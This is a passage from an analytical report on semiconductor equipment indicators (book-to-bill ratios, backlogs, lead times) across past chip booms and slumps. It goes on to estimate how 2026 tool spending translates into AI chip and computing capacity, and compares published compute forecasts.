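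For the scarcest tools, even a large deposit may not prevent over-ordering. In the earlier example, each missing $6 million machine left $194 million of other tools idle. If those tools lose their value over five years, a three-month delay wastes $9.7 million, while a 20% deposit on a spare machine is $1.2 million. Ordering the spare is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than about one in nine, so a careful chipmaker might order several machines that it will probably cancel. Down payments on EUV tools are therefore good evidence that chipmakers fear a shortage, but weaker evidence of how many machines they will use.

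### Why large, regular customers may exaggerate less

A large buyer gains less from inflating its order, because when it orders more, the supplier fills a smaller share of every order, including the buyer's own. In the example with a cancellation fee equal to a third of the profit from a tool, two chipmakers each ordered 150 tools. If ten chipmakers each needed 100 tools and shared 750, they would each order 270, although tools would be no scarcer.

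Regular customers also have a reputation to protect. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that a long relationship can keep a buyer from exaggerating its forecasts because the supplier can punish it for doing so. This is more likely to work when the industry is stable and exaggeration is easy to detect. Toolmakers' engineers work inside their customers' fabs and can often see whether a cleanroom is ready, so they have a fair chance of spotting an order for a tool that the customer has no space to install. But the industry was hardly stable in 2026, and a forecast for a building that doesn't exist yet is much harder to check.

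There is also evidence against the idea. *Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games* (2018) reports an experiment in which orders rose when fewer buyers shared a supplier. Terwiesch and colleagues studied a chipmaker that was the world's most important buyer of chipmaking tools and dealt with the same suppliers for years, yet nearly half of its forecast orders never became firm. It was powerful enough to cancel without a penalty. Large customers may therefore be more careful than small ones with orders that cost money to cancel, but not with forecasts they can cancel for free.

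By these standards, ASML's EUV orders should be among the more reliable figures in 2026, because they come from a few large chipmakers that have begun to make down payments and have no other supplier. VAT's orders should be less reliable, because toolmakers have good reason to stockpile valves and are reacting to forecasts that their own customers may have exaggerated.

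## How the indicators performed in past booms and slumps

Buyers had reason to exaggerate their orders in earlier booms too, so those booms show how much a forecaster could have learned from the figures despite that incentive. The boom of 2000, the memory boom of 2017 and 2018, and the shortage that began in 2021 are recent enough to examine closely. In each one, a forecaster would have wanted to know when tool sales would turn and whether chipmakers could get the tools they wanted. An indicator that helped answer one of these questions often didn't help answer the other.

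### The boom of 2000 and the slump of 2001

In November 1999, North American toolmakers' orders reached $1.70 billion a month, 4% above the previous record, according to Tech Monitor (1999). The previous record, in November 1997, came just before a downturn, but after November 1999 orders kept rising for most of another year.

The table gives three-month averages in billions of dollars, taken from Shepard's *Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International Reports Record Orders* (2000), Vision Systems Design's *Book-to-bill ratio drops steadily* (2001) and other monthly reports of SEMI's data. Where only two of the three figures were available, the third is calculated from them.

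| Month | Orders | Shipments | Book-to-bill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.34 |
| April 2000 | 2.7 | 1.9 | about 1.4 |
| September 2000 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.16 |
| October 2000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.17 |
| November 2000 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| January 2001 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| March 2001 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| April 2001 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| June 2001 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.54 |

Orders and shipments both peaked in October 2000. The ratio of orders to shipments had peaked about six months earlier, because shipments rose by about a third from April to October while orders rose by only about an eighth. Order growth was slowing, and someone who watched the ratio's direction rather than its level could have seen the slump coming.

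SEMI blamed the season for a dip in orders in September 2000 (Semiconductor Digest, *Semi Equipment Industry Posts $2.8B September Orders*, 2000). In *SEMI posts October book-to-bill ratio of 1.17* (2000), its president said that orders had "reaccelerated". A month later, he called the new decline widely anticipated, but still pointed to chipmakers' plans to expand production on 300mm wafers in 2001 (*North American semiconductor equipment industry posts $2.74B November orders*, 2000).

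The ratio didn't fall below 1 until December, two months after sales had peaked. SEMI usually took three or four weeks to publish a month's figures, so outsiders probably saw December's in late January. That was too late to predict the peak, but still useful, because shipments fell by nearly half between January and June.

The first published ratios were also higher than the final ones. SEMI first put the ratio at 0.77 for February (Vision Systems Design, *Semiconductor equipment orders plunge*, 2001) and 0.64 for March (*Semiconductor equipment sales continue to decline*, 2001), but later revised them to 0.71 and 0.59. Testing the ratio on revised data will therefore make it look more useful than it was at the time.

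The ratio for April was 0.42. Analysts had expected about 0.60, according to InternetNews' *The Chips Are Down*. Computerworld (2001) reported that SEMI blamed the low figure mainly on cancelled orders. Orders fell more suddenly than the three-month average suggests. The average fell by about $0.5 billion between March and April, so orders in April alone were about $1.5 billion lower than in January. If January's orders were close to the three-month average of $1.9 billion for that month, April's were less than half a billion after cancellations.

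By June the ratio had risen to 0.54, according to Vision Systems Design's *SEMI book-to-bill ratio increases to 0.54* (2001). It rose only because shipments had fallen by more than a fifth; orders had not recovered.

Applied Materials entered its 2001 financial year, which ended that October, with a backlog of $4.4 billion. It reported that customers cancelled $882 million of orders during the year, equal to 20% of that backlog. But the main problem was that new orders fell 69% between the last quarter of financial 2000 and the last quarter of financial 2001. Sales fell 57% over the same period. The backlog protected sales for about two quarters.

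The shortage of tools in 2000 was probably mild, at least at Applied Materials. Its backlog equalled 3.2 months of sales at the latest quarter's pace in October 1999, and 4.5 months a year later. The implied wait grew by little more than a month over that year, while quarterly sales rose by 81%.

The industry ratio is consistent with this. In January 2000, orders were 119% higher than a year before. With growth that fast and a constant lead time of four months, the ratio would be 2.19^(1/3), or 1.30. The actual ratio was 1.34, so nearly all of it reflected growth in orders rather than longer waits. Lithography tools may have been in shorter supply, but Applied didn't make them, so its figures wouldn't show this. Applied also counted only orders due to ship within 12 months, so its backlog would have missed a longer queue.

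Applied's implied wait was even longer in the slump. In October 2001 its backlog equalled 6.5 months of sales, or 5.1 months without an accounting change that had put $571 million back into the backlog. The implied wait grew because chipmakers had rescheduled deliveries, which kept orders on the books while sales collapsed, and not because tools were scarcer than in the boom. Backlog divided by sales is a fair estimate of the wait only while the toolmaker is shipping as fast as it can.

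The book-to-bill ratio also gave a misleading sign of recovery. In March 2002 it reached 1.04, its first reading above 1 in 16 months, and SEMI's president saw "prospects for an improving industry revenue picture", according to Vision Systems Design. But in April 2003 the ratio was 0.86 and orders were 26% lower than a year earlier (*Semiconductor equipment book-to-bill ratio drops to 0.86* (2003)).

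### The memory boom of 2017 and 2018

The book-to-bill ratio wrongly signalled weak demand just before the 2017 boom. It was 0.91 in October 2016 and 0.96 in November, meaning orders were lower than billings. Yet North American toolmakers' monthly billings rose by about half, from $1.61 billion that November to about $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2017.

In November 2016, SEMI (2016) predicted that spending on 3D NAND memory, leading-edge processors and advanced packaging would rise in 2017. SEMI's knowledge of which factories chipmakers planned to equip was more useful than the ratio.

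Readings slightly below 1 had been common for years. In monthly figures from YCharts, the ratio dropped below 1 six times between January 2013 and December 2016, not counting one month that rounds to 1.00. No slump on the scale of 2001 followed any of these drops.

SEMI stopped publishing the book-to-bill ratio as the boom began, so it is unknown whether the ratio would have signaled the peak in advance. According to SEMI, equipment sales reached a record $64.5 billion in 2018, but that figure did not help predict the fall of about 7% in 2019, when memory makers cut back.

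Sales at contract chipmakers turned earlier. In mid-2018, Custer's *2018 and 2019 global electronic supply chain forecasts plus a leading indicator* noted that combined sales at 14 Taiwanese companies had dropped sharply in June, and that if they stayed weak they might "signal an imminent chip slowdown". World chip sales began to fall about four months later. The Taiwanese companies publish their sales about ten days after each month ends, according to SEMI's *Global Growth Slows in Fourth Quarter*, so outsiders could have used most of that lead. But ECB (2019) research dates the turn in the global technology cycle to early 2018, so by that broader measure the warning was already late.

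There is little evidence of a general tool shortage in this boom. Toolmakers raised their billings by half in about a year, which they couldn't have done if their plants or suppliers had been close to their limits. Some types of tool may still have been scarce.

### The shortage of 2021 to 2023

Tools did become scarce in the third boom, partly because the supply chain cut back when the pandemic began in 2020. Companies stopped ordering chips, chipmakers ordered less from their suppliers, and ASML cut its commitments to its own suppliers, according to ASML's *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration*. Demand then recovered quickly. Wittenstein (2021) reported in *Chip machinery makers emerge as big winners in supply crunch* that by March 2021 a lack of chips was disrupting car production and chipmakers were rushing to add capacity.

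The first reports of long waits were about machines that package chips or make the boards beneath them, most of which fall outside WFE. The trade outlet SemiMedia reported in 2021 that waits for one packaging tool had grown from 1–3 months to 5–8 months. Mitsubishi Electric was quoting more than 12 months for some of its laser drills, and some customers had ordered 50 or 100 machines at once. Orders that large may have exceeded what the customers needed. In TechRadar's *The global chip shortage has created a shortage of...chipmaking machines*, an analyst at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research called the delays "a chain reaction", because companies that wanted to make more components first had to wait for equipment.

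A clear sign that wafer tools were also short appeared in January 2022. ASML's customers usually had their machines tested in the Netherlands before delivery, which took two weeks to a month. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Fortune (2022) that customers no longer wanted to wait and that ASML was shipping machines without those tests. A chipmaker that skips the tests risks finding faults in its own fab, so it must want the machine badly. Skipping the tests also shortened the real wait without necessarily reducing ASML's backlog, which can include machines already in customers' fabs.

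In April, Nikkei reported that Applied, Lam, KLA and ASML had warned customers of waits of up to 18 months for some machines. The causes included shortages of lenses, valves, pumps and microcontrollers, according to TechSpot's *Equipment delays are slowing chipmakers' expansion plans*. Microcontrollers are chips, so the chip shortage was slowing production of the tools needed to end it. SEMI's *Chipping in for equipment suppliers* asked chip companies to give toolmakers priority, arguing that tools need so few chips that other buyers would hardly notice.

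Later in 2022, Evertiq reported TrendForce's estimate that typical lead times had reached 12 to 18 months and would grow to 18 to 30 months. TrendForce thought that older lithography tools, known as DUV, were the scarcest, followed by deposition and etch tools. It left EUV tools out of the estimate because their yearly output was fixed.

Outsiders can't show that toolmakers warned of delays before chipmakers did, because the same Nikkei report revealed the toolmakers' warnings and the chipmakers' worries, according to SemiMedia (2022). TSMC, UMC, Intel and Samsung feared that late tools would affect their expansions, some of which were due to start in 2023. The warning therefore came months before the delays could reduce chip output at those sites, but about a year after the chip shortage had become front-page news.

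Spending forecasts were harder to interpret. In June 2022, SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending Expected to Reach Record $109 Billion in 2022* (2022) predicted 20% growth for the year, after a 42% rise in 2021. A few months later, SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach All-Time High* (2022) lowered the forecast to just under $100 billion, or growth of about 10%. The cut could have reflected weaker demand, but a shortage of parts for toolmakers would also slow spending while waits grew. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the chip market was weakening too.

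Lead times did not predict that weakness, because waits for tools were still growing in the months when chip demand began to fall. Electronics companies had built up large stocks of chips during the shortage. They then ran down those stocks and cancelled orders with chipmakers, according to *Performance and Outlook of the Electronics Cluster in Singapore*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

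Chipmakers' spending plans were a better warning sign. Bill Jewell, an industry analyst, asked in October 2021 whether capital spending was too strong. He repeated the warning in April 2022, noting that 13 companies planned to increase their spending by more than 40% that year. He later wrote in *The Semiconductor Market Downturn Has Started* that the slump had begun. He was right about chips, but world equipment sales barely fell in 2023.

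Postponed and cancelled orders did much less damage to toolmakers' backlogs after 2022 than in 2001. No industry-wide figure exists for these orders, but sales outside China fell by about 15% over two years, which sets a rough limit on the damage. In 2001, Applied's sales more than halved within a year. Without the surge in Chinese buying, some of the record orders of 2022 might have turned out much more like those of 2000.

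### Statistical tests

Formal tests could be more reliable than a reading of three episodes, but most of them cover chips rather than tools. SEMI notes that equipment sales swing much more than chip sales, so a method that forecasts chip sales well may not forecast equipment sales well.

Fargher, Gorman and Wilkins (1998), in *Timely Industry Information as an Assurance Service*, studied all 36 monthly announcements of the American chip industry's old book-to-bill ratio from 1994 to 1996. They measured how the shares of 70 semiconductor companies moved over two days around each one. Share prices moved significantly, at the 10% level, around eight of the announcements. Chance alone would produce three or four such results, and it would produce eight or more only about 2% of the time if the months were independent.

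Share prices rose on average when the ratio went up, but did not react significantly when it went down. The study therefore shows that investors believed the ratio contained news, but it doesn't show whether they were right. Fargher and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Chandra and others that comes closer to testing prediction. It found that changes in the ratio were correlated with later changes in companies' quarterly earnings.

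Chow and Choy (2006), in *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators*, forecast world chip sales using indicators of expectations, orders, inventories and prices. They used a vector autoregression, in which each series depends on recent values of all the others. They first ran Granger tests to check whether an indicator's past values improved a forecast based on past sales alone. They then compared several models' forecasts for months not used to fit them. A Bayesian version, which keeps the estimates close to a simple starting assumption unless the data strongly contradict it, forecast best and predicted the turning points of the boom and slump around 2000.

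An earlier version of the study used a simpler model, which beat a forecast based on past sales alone but only matched a single index that combined the indicators. Orders were one of several inputs in both versions, so neither result shows how well orders would have done on their own. Chow and Choy also knew how the cycle had ended when they chose their indicators, which makes predicting its turning points easier.

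*A Markov regime-switching model for the semiconductor industry cycles* (Liu and Chyi, 2006) treats the industry as switching between states, such as growth and recession, and estimates the probability of being in each. *Inventory change, capacity utilization and the semiconductor industry cycle* (Liu, Chung and Chang, 2013) adds inventories and the share of chipmaking capacity in use. It reports satisfactory forecasts of the probability of a recession on data outside its sample. The 2013 model contains no order figures, which makes sense if chipmakers stop ordering tools because they already have unsold chips and idle fabs.

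*Semiconductor industry cycles* compared a wide range of models and found Bayesian ones more accurate than simpler alternatives. It recommended models that switch between states for predicting turning points.

In *Taking the Pulse of the Tech Sector*, Hobijn, Stiroh and Antoniades built a monthly index of the wider technology sector for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using data for 1970 to 2003. It combines employment, production, shipments, investment and consumer purchases, but not orders. The index fell 18% between November 2000 and October 2001. Toolmakers' book-to-bill ratio did not drop below 1 until December 2000, so that threshold gave no advance warning of the technology slump either. The index's correlation with economic growth in the following quarter was only 0.01 before 1990 but 0.41 afterwards, so the relationship between an industry figure and what follows it can evidently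 change a lot within a few decades.

The tests of the book-to-bill ratio would be hard to repeat on recent data. IHS Markit's *Book It*, a set of measures for choosing semiconductor shares, uses bookings and backlog instead of the ratio because too few companies still report it.

None of these studies tests whether an indicator can detect a tool shortage. That would require a record of the tools chipmakers wanted but couldn't get on time. The records Terwiesch and colleagues used come closest, because they include the delivery dates a chipmaker requested and the dates its suppliers delivered, but they cover one buyer for less than two years.

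### What a few cycles can prove

In 1993 Advanced Forecasting predicted a chip recession for the following year, but chip sales grew by about a third in 1994. When the company made its forecast, excess orders had passed their 1984 peak, which had come before one of the industry's worst slumps, and the book-to-bill ratio was falling. The company claimed that its model had predicted every turning point since 1986 (Tech Monitor, 1993).

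A perfect record over a few cycles is weak evidence that an indicator is reliable. An indicator that has predicted three turns out of three could still miss up to 63% of turns in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 chip downturns, and an indicator that had predicted all of them could still miss up to 19%. Both figures assume that the industry works the same way throughout, which it surely doesn't.

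Hindsight can also make a signal look more reliable than it was. The book-to-bill ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.17 in 2000, before the slump, but it fell by about as much in 2016, from 1.15 in March to 0.91 in October, before a boom.

The first table covers turns in sales. Leads run from the month of the signal, before any delay in publication.

| Signal | What happened to sales | Result | Lead |
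|---|---|---|---|
| Record tool orders, November 1997 | Downturn soon afterwards | Miss | None |
| Book-to-bill ratio starts falling, April 2000 | Tool sales peaked in October 2000 | Correct | 6 months |
| Applied's record backlog, October 2000 | Its sales fell 57% in a year | Miss | None |
| Ratio falls below 1, December 2000 | Tool sales had already peaked | Correct, but late | 2 months after the peak |
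| Ratio rises above 1, March 2002 | Orders were lower a year later | False sign of recovery | None |
| Ratio falls below 1 six times, 2013 to 2016 | No major slump | False alarms | None |
| Taiwanese chipmakers' sales drop, June 2018 | Chip sales fell from late 2018 | Correct | About 4 months |
| Chipmakers plan very high spending, October 2021 | Chip sales fell from mid-2022, but tool sales barely fell | Correct for chips, false alarm for tools | 6 months or more |
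| SEMI forecasts a slump, July 2023 | Tool sales fell 1% | False alarm | None |
| ASML's weak bookings, 2024 | Its sales rose in 2025 | False alarm | None |

The second table covers tool shortages. Only the 2021–2022 boom had a well-documented shortage, so the correct results for lead times all come from that one case.

| Signal | Were tools short? | Result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-bill ratio of 1.34 or more, early 2000 | Slightly, at Applied | Mostly a false alarm | None |
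| Applied's backlog rises relative to sales, October 2000 | Slightly | Correct | None |
| Applied's backlog rises relative to sales, October 2001 | No | False alarm | None |
| Record spending, 2018 | Probably not in general | False alarm, if taken as a sign of shortage | None |
| Long waits for packaging equipment, 2021 | Yes, for wafer tools by early 2022 | Correct | Several months |
| ASML ships machines without the usual tests, January 2022 | Yes | Correct | 3 months before reports of 18-month waits |
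| Toolmakers warn of 18-month waits, April 2022 | Yes | Correct | None over chipmakers' own worries |
| SEMI lowers its spending forecast, later in 2022 | Yes | Miss, if taken as a sign of weak demand alone | None |

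## Using equipment data to forecast AI computing capacity

A forecaster who knows that tools are scarce still has to estimate how many AI chips the industry can make with the tools it gets. This requires converting equipment spending into wafers, wafers into chips, and chips into computing power. Public figures for 2026 make the estimate possible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

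### From tool spending to AI chips

The first input is total WFE for 2026. Lam Research's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts it in the mid-$150 billions, and this calculation uses $155 billion.

Only part of wafer fab equipment (WFE) spending goes to leading-edge logic, which includes AI processors. In April, SEMI forecast that logic of all kinds would account for $228 billion of the $478 billion spent on 300mm fabs from 2027 to 2029, or 48%, and DRAM for another 23%. If about three-quarters of the logic spending goes to the leading edge, leading-edge logic's share of WFE is roughly 35%, or $54 billion in 2026.

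Applied Materials expects leading-edge logic, DRAM and packaging to make up about 80% of WFE growth in 2026 and 2027. That percentage applies only to the increase in spending, not to the full $155 billion. In October 2025, Lam put that year's WFE slightly above $105 billion, according to *Earnings call transcript*. On Lam's figures, WFE grew by nearly $50 billion in 2026, and Applied's three areas account for about $40 billion of that.

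The next input is the cost of the tools needed to process 1,000 wafers a month. Chipmakers don't publish it, but it can be estimated from figures that Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave in a March 2026 podcast interview. A wafer made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process passes through an EUV tool about 20 times. One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so it completes 590,000 passes a year. A line making 1,000 wafers a month needs 240,000 passes a year, or 0.41 of an EUV tool, worth about $140 million.

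Patel puts lithography at about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip. If EUV tools have the same share of equipment spending, the full set of tools for 1,000 wafers a month costs about $460 million. If their share is 23%, which was ASML's share of all WFE in 2025, the set costs about $600 million. At a middle value of $530 million, $54 billion buys capacity for 102,000 wafers a month. Newer processes cost more. Lam told investors in January that the latest type of transistor adds about $1 billion to its potential sales for every 100,000 wafers a month of capacity, according to MarketBeat.

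TSMC's reported plans are consistent with this estimate. TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* reports that its 2-nanometre capacity would rise from 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 to 100,000 by the end of the year, and its 3-nanometre capacity would reach about 180,000. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 133,000 3-nanometre wafers a month at the end of 2025. On these figures, TSMC would add between 90,000 and 150,000 wafers a month in 2026, depending on its 2-nanometre capacity at the start of the year.

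Not all of these wafers become AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI's share of new capacity could be lower at first because, according to Patel, the 2-nanometre process is so far suitable only for mobile chips. But when a phone maker moves to 2-nanometre chips, it frees 3-nanometre wafers for AI.

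The number of chips from each wafer depends on the yield, which is the share of dies (the pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) that work. Large AI chips combine several dies.

chips per wafer = dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

If a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work and each chip uses two dies, the wafer produces 21 chips. If only 50% work, it produces 15. The real numbers seem to be lower. Chiam and colleagues estimated that 25% of the 437,000 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead be used to make 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is about six Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin estimate probably includes the wafers needed for the processors and networking chips that go with each Rubin, since Nvidia makes those on the same process.

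Forecasters often measure AI chips by the power of the data centre they would fill. Patel estimates that one gigawatt (GW) of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process, a figure that already accounts for yield. At six or so Rubins per wafer, this implies about 2.8 kilowatts for each Rubin and everything that supports it.

The table shows the whole calculation. The ranges are judgements, each meant to have about a 90% chance of including the true value. The last column shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

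| Input | Central value | Range | AI chips per year from new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFE in 2026 | $155 billion | $150–160 billion | 13.0–13.8 GW |
| Share for leading-edge logic | 35% | 27–45% | 10.3–17.2 GW |
| Tools for 1,000 wafers a month | $530 million | $400–700 million | 10.1–17.8 GW |
| Share of new wafers used for AI | 60% | 42–86% | 9.4–19.2 GW |
| 3-nanometre wafers per GW | 55,000 | 45,000–67,000 | 11.0–16.4 GW |
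| All central values | | | 13.4 GW |

The tools bought in 2026 will eventually make between 8 and 23 GW of AI chips a year, assuming errors in the inputs are independent. The share of wafers used for AI contributes about two-fifths of the uncertainty, more than any other input. Total WFE spending, the most quoted figure, contributes less than 1%. A better estimate of how TSMC divides its wafers would therefore improve the forecast more than a more precise spending total.

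The last step is to convert chips into computing power, usually counted in H100 equivalents, after Nvidia's 2022 chip. By Patel's figures, a Rubin does about 5,000 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, roughly five times as many as an H100. A wafer of Rubins therefore equals about 32 H100s, and 13.4 GW of Rubin chips equals about 24 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* equates the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 with 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU, so a wafer of TPUs equals about 34 H100s.

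### New capacity and installed capacity

A 30% rise in tool spending doesn't raise chip output by 30%, because most output comes from tools that chipmakers already own. Ignoring old tools that they retire,

capacity next year = capacity this year + tool spending ÷ cost per unit of capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price, then scaling up to include other chipmakers. For the last quarter of 2025, this gives 445,000 3-nanometre wafers and 640,000 5-nanometre wafers worldwide, or about 362,000 a month in total. The table adds the new capacity estimated above and compares two possibilities for 2027, in thousands of wafers a month.

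| | Spending stays flat in 2027 | Spending rises 30% in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 362 | 362 |
| Added by 2026 spending | 102 | 102 |
| Added by 2027 spending | 102 | 133 |
| Total | 566 | 597 |

The extra spending raises total capacity by only 5%. In the second case, capacity grows 29% from 2027 spending, but it would have grown 22% even if spending had not risen.

AI chip output could still grow faster than total capacity if AI companies outbid everyone else for the new wafers. The additional 31,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 4 GW of AI chips a year if 60% of them went to AI chips, and nearly 7 GW if all of them did.

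### From order to working AI chips

According to Cohen and colleagues, a tool took about a year to go from the chipmaker's forecast to qualification, and the first wafers then took up to six months. AI chips need further steps. Epoch AI assumes that a finished logic wafer reaches the buyer as part of a chip about 10 weeks later, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. About eight weeks before the sale, TSMC joins the logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies are made 16 weeks before shipment.

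On this timetable, a tool that enters a forecast in December 2026 would contribute to AI chips on sale from about August 2028. The wait for an EUV tool could push that date into 2029. ASML's backlog implied a wait of about 14 months from the end of 2025, and the tool isn't ready to use when it arrives. Patel says ASML takes each one apart to ship it on several planes, then reassembles and tests it at the fab over many months.

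Installing a tool, processing its first wafers and packaging the chips take perhaps a year in total after the toolmaker invoices the tool. Tools sold in 2026 therefore mostly affect AI chips sold in 2027 and early 2028. Toolmakers expect wafer fab equipment spending of more than $200 billion in 2027, but that would add little to the supply of AI chips before 2028.

Different tools also arrive at different times. In November 2025, Applied Materials said in its *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that leading-edge logic makers had recently spent more on advanced lithography, and correctly took this as a sign that they would buy other tools in 2026.

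A long wait for tools may not delay chips if the chipmaker still has to build the fab. Patel estimates that building a fab takes two to three years. A chipmaker that starts building in January 2027 and expects to finish two years later can order a tool with an 18-month wait as late as July 2027. Lam told analysts in October 2025 that its lead times were generally shorter than the time it takes to build a fab. Tools limit output mainly when finished fabs are empty, or when the wait grows after the chipmaker has planned its order.

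### Lam's rule of thumb

In October 2025, Lam estimated that every $100 billion of "incremental data center investment" requires roughly $8 billion of WFE. Lam said the estimate covers advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory, solid-state storage and packaging, but it didn't publish the calculation. When a Bank of America analyst asked how much of the $100 billion is spent on semiconductors, Lam said it didn't know the precise number. A year later, its chief executive, Tim Archer, put the WFE figure at about $10 billion without explaining the change. AI systems may need more equipment than before, or he may have been rounding.

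Lam's rule can be checked against the earlier calculation. Patel estimates that a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion, so $100 billion buys 2 GW and the rule implies $4 billion to $5 billion of WFE per GW. The logic tools for 1 GW a year cost about $2.4 billion at the central values above, which leaves $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion for memory, storage and packaging tools.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips also needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, or about 14,000 a month over a year. The tools for 1,000 DRAM wafers a month would therefore have to cost no more than $110 million to $180 million, far less than the tools for the same number of logic wafers. This is plausible, because Patel's totals imply only about five EUV passes for each DRAM wafer. But data centres vary in cost, and Epoch AI puts one large Amazon site for Anthropic at $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At that price, almost nothing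 would be left for memory tools under Lam's rule.

Making 13.4 GW of AI chips a year would then require $21 billion to $35 billion of memory, storage and packaging tools. DRAM tool sales in 2026 should be about $42 billion if DRAM keeps the share of WFE that SEMI forecast in July. Much of that spending is on upgrades and tools for ordinary memory, so a memory shortage could easily keep AI chip production below 13.4 GW a year even if logic tools are plentiful. Packaging could also fall short. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity will grow by about 43% in 2026, although Chiam and colleagues note that chip designers can use other packaging companies.

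Lam's rule makes most sense if "incremental" means a lasting rise in yearly investment. If companies raise their data centre spending from $400 billion a year to $500 billion and keep it there, chipmakers need to buy another $8 billion to $10 billion of tools only once, because they can use those tools every year. Data centre spending could therefore stay at a record level while tool orders fell.

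On this reading, tools that can supply 13.4 GW a year would support about $670 billion of additional yearly data centre investment, or $400 billion to $1.2 trillion on the wider range. Tools bought in 2026 will limit AI only if companies want to raise their yearly spending by more than that once the tools are running. Applying the rule only to the $40 billion of WFE growth in Applied's three areas would give a lower estimate of $400 billion to $500 billion.

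### How published forecasts treat equipment

Patel uses tool output to estimate the upper limit on AI computing capacity. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV passes for logic and memory combined, or 3.5 tools running for a year. He expects chipmakers to have about 700 EUV tools by the end of the decade, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if the tools were used for nothing else. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would be about a quarter of that annual output.

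The ceiling holds only if ASML can't expand much faster. The 3.5 tools cost $1.2 billion, so doubling their price would add just 2.4% to the cost of a gigawatt, and AI companies would surely pay it. Patel argues that ASML's suppliers haven't tried to expand enough because they don't believe demand will grow so much. Zeiss, which supplies ASML's optics, makes about 18 precision mirrors for each tool with a small, highly specialised workforce that it can't quickly enlarge.

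ASML's plans have already raised this ceiling a little. In March, Patel expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 EUV tools a year by 2030. By October, the company was looking for ways to make more than about 110 in 2028. If it made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers would have about 755 tools, enough for 216 GW a year.

Chiam and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, base their near-term forecast of AI chip supply on a different limit, TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer capacity. They expect a lack of cleanrooms to keep TSMC from meeting demand for about two years from March 2026. This is compatible with Patel's forecast that ASML's tools will become the main limit later, by 2028 or 2029.

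Epoch AI bases its main figures on AI chip sales, which it estimates from company accounts and other reports rather than from tool output. It finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There is some sign of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

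By January 2026, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If sales grow 2.5 times a year, about 9 million of those were sold in 2025, and sales would reach about 22.5 million in 2026 and 56 million in 2027. Adding the estimated 24 million from new tools to 2026 sales gives only about 46 million for 2027. The other 10 million would have to come from better chips or from wafers that now go to phones and computers.

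AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25 times a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. It attributes 1.35 times a year to more efficient chips and 1.65 times to making more of them. Equipment affects the forecast only indirectly, as one of the factors behind the growth in chip production. The forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's trend would bring the total to about 94 million by the end of 2027, and the tool-based estimate to about 84 million.

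If computing power per wafer keeps growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, AI needs only 1.85 times as many wafers each year to stay on Epoch AI's trend. In 2030, it would then use enough wafers to make about 150 GW of Rubin chips, or three-quarters of Patel's ceiling. Without better chips, it would reach the ceiling in 2029.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, checks its forecast against the supply of chipmaking tools. It projects that AI data centres will reach about 370 GW in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of EUV lithography. It calculates that EUV tools could make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031, or about half that if other products used the remaining capacity. Growing from 30 GW to 370 GW would take about 340 GW of new chips, which is 39% to 44% of all EUV capacity over those six years.

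Europe 2031 builds on work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The group previously forecast 435 GW by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the group's newer forecast as 300 GW.

*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) describes a report by the energy data firm Enverus that treats new EUV tools as the main input to AI growth. It recommends watching five quarterly signals, from EUV orders to the use of packaging capacity. ASML no longer publishes quarterly bookings, so outsiders can follow EUV orders only once a year.

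| Forecast | Role of tool output | What the numbers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Ceiling | Up to 200 GW of new AI chips a year by 2030 |
| Chiam and colleagues | Indirect; wafer capacity and cleanrooms set the limit | AI uses 86% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | None | Computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year |
| AI 2027 | Indirect, through growth in chip production | 100 million H100 equivalents in total by the end of 2027 |
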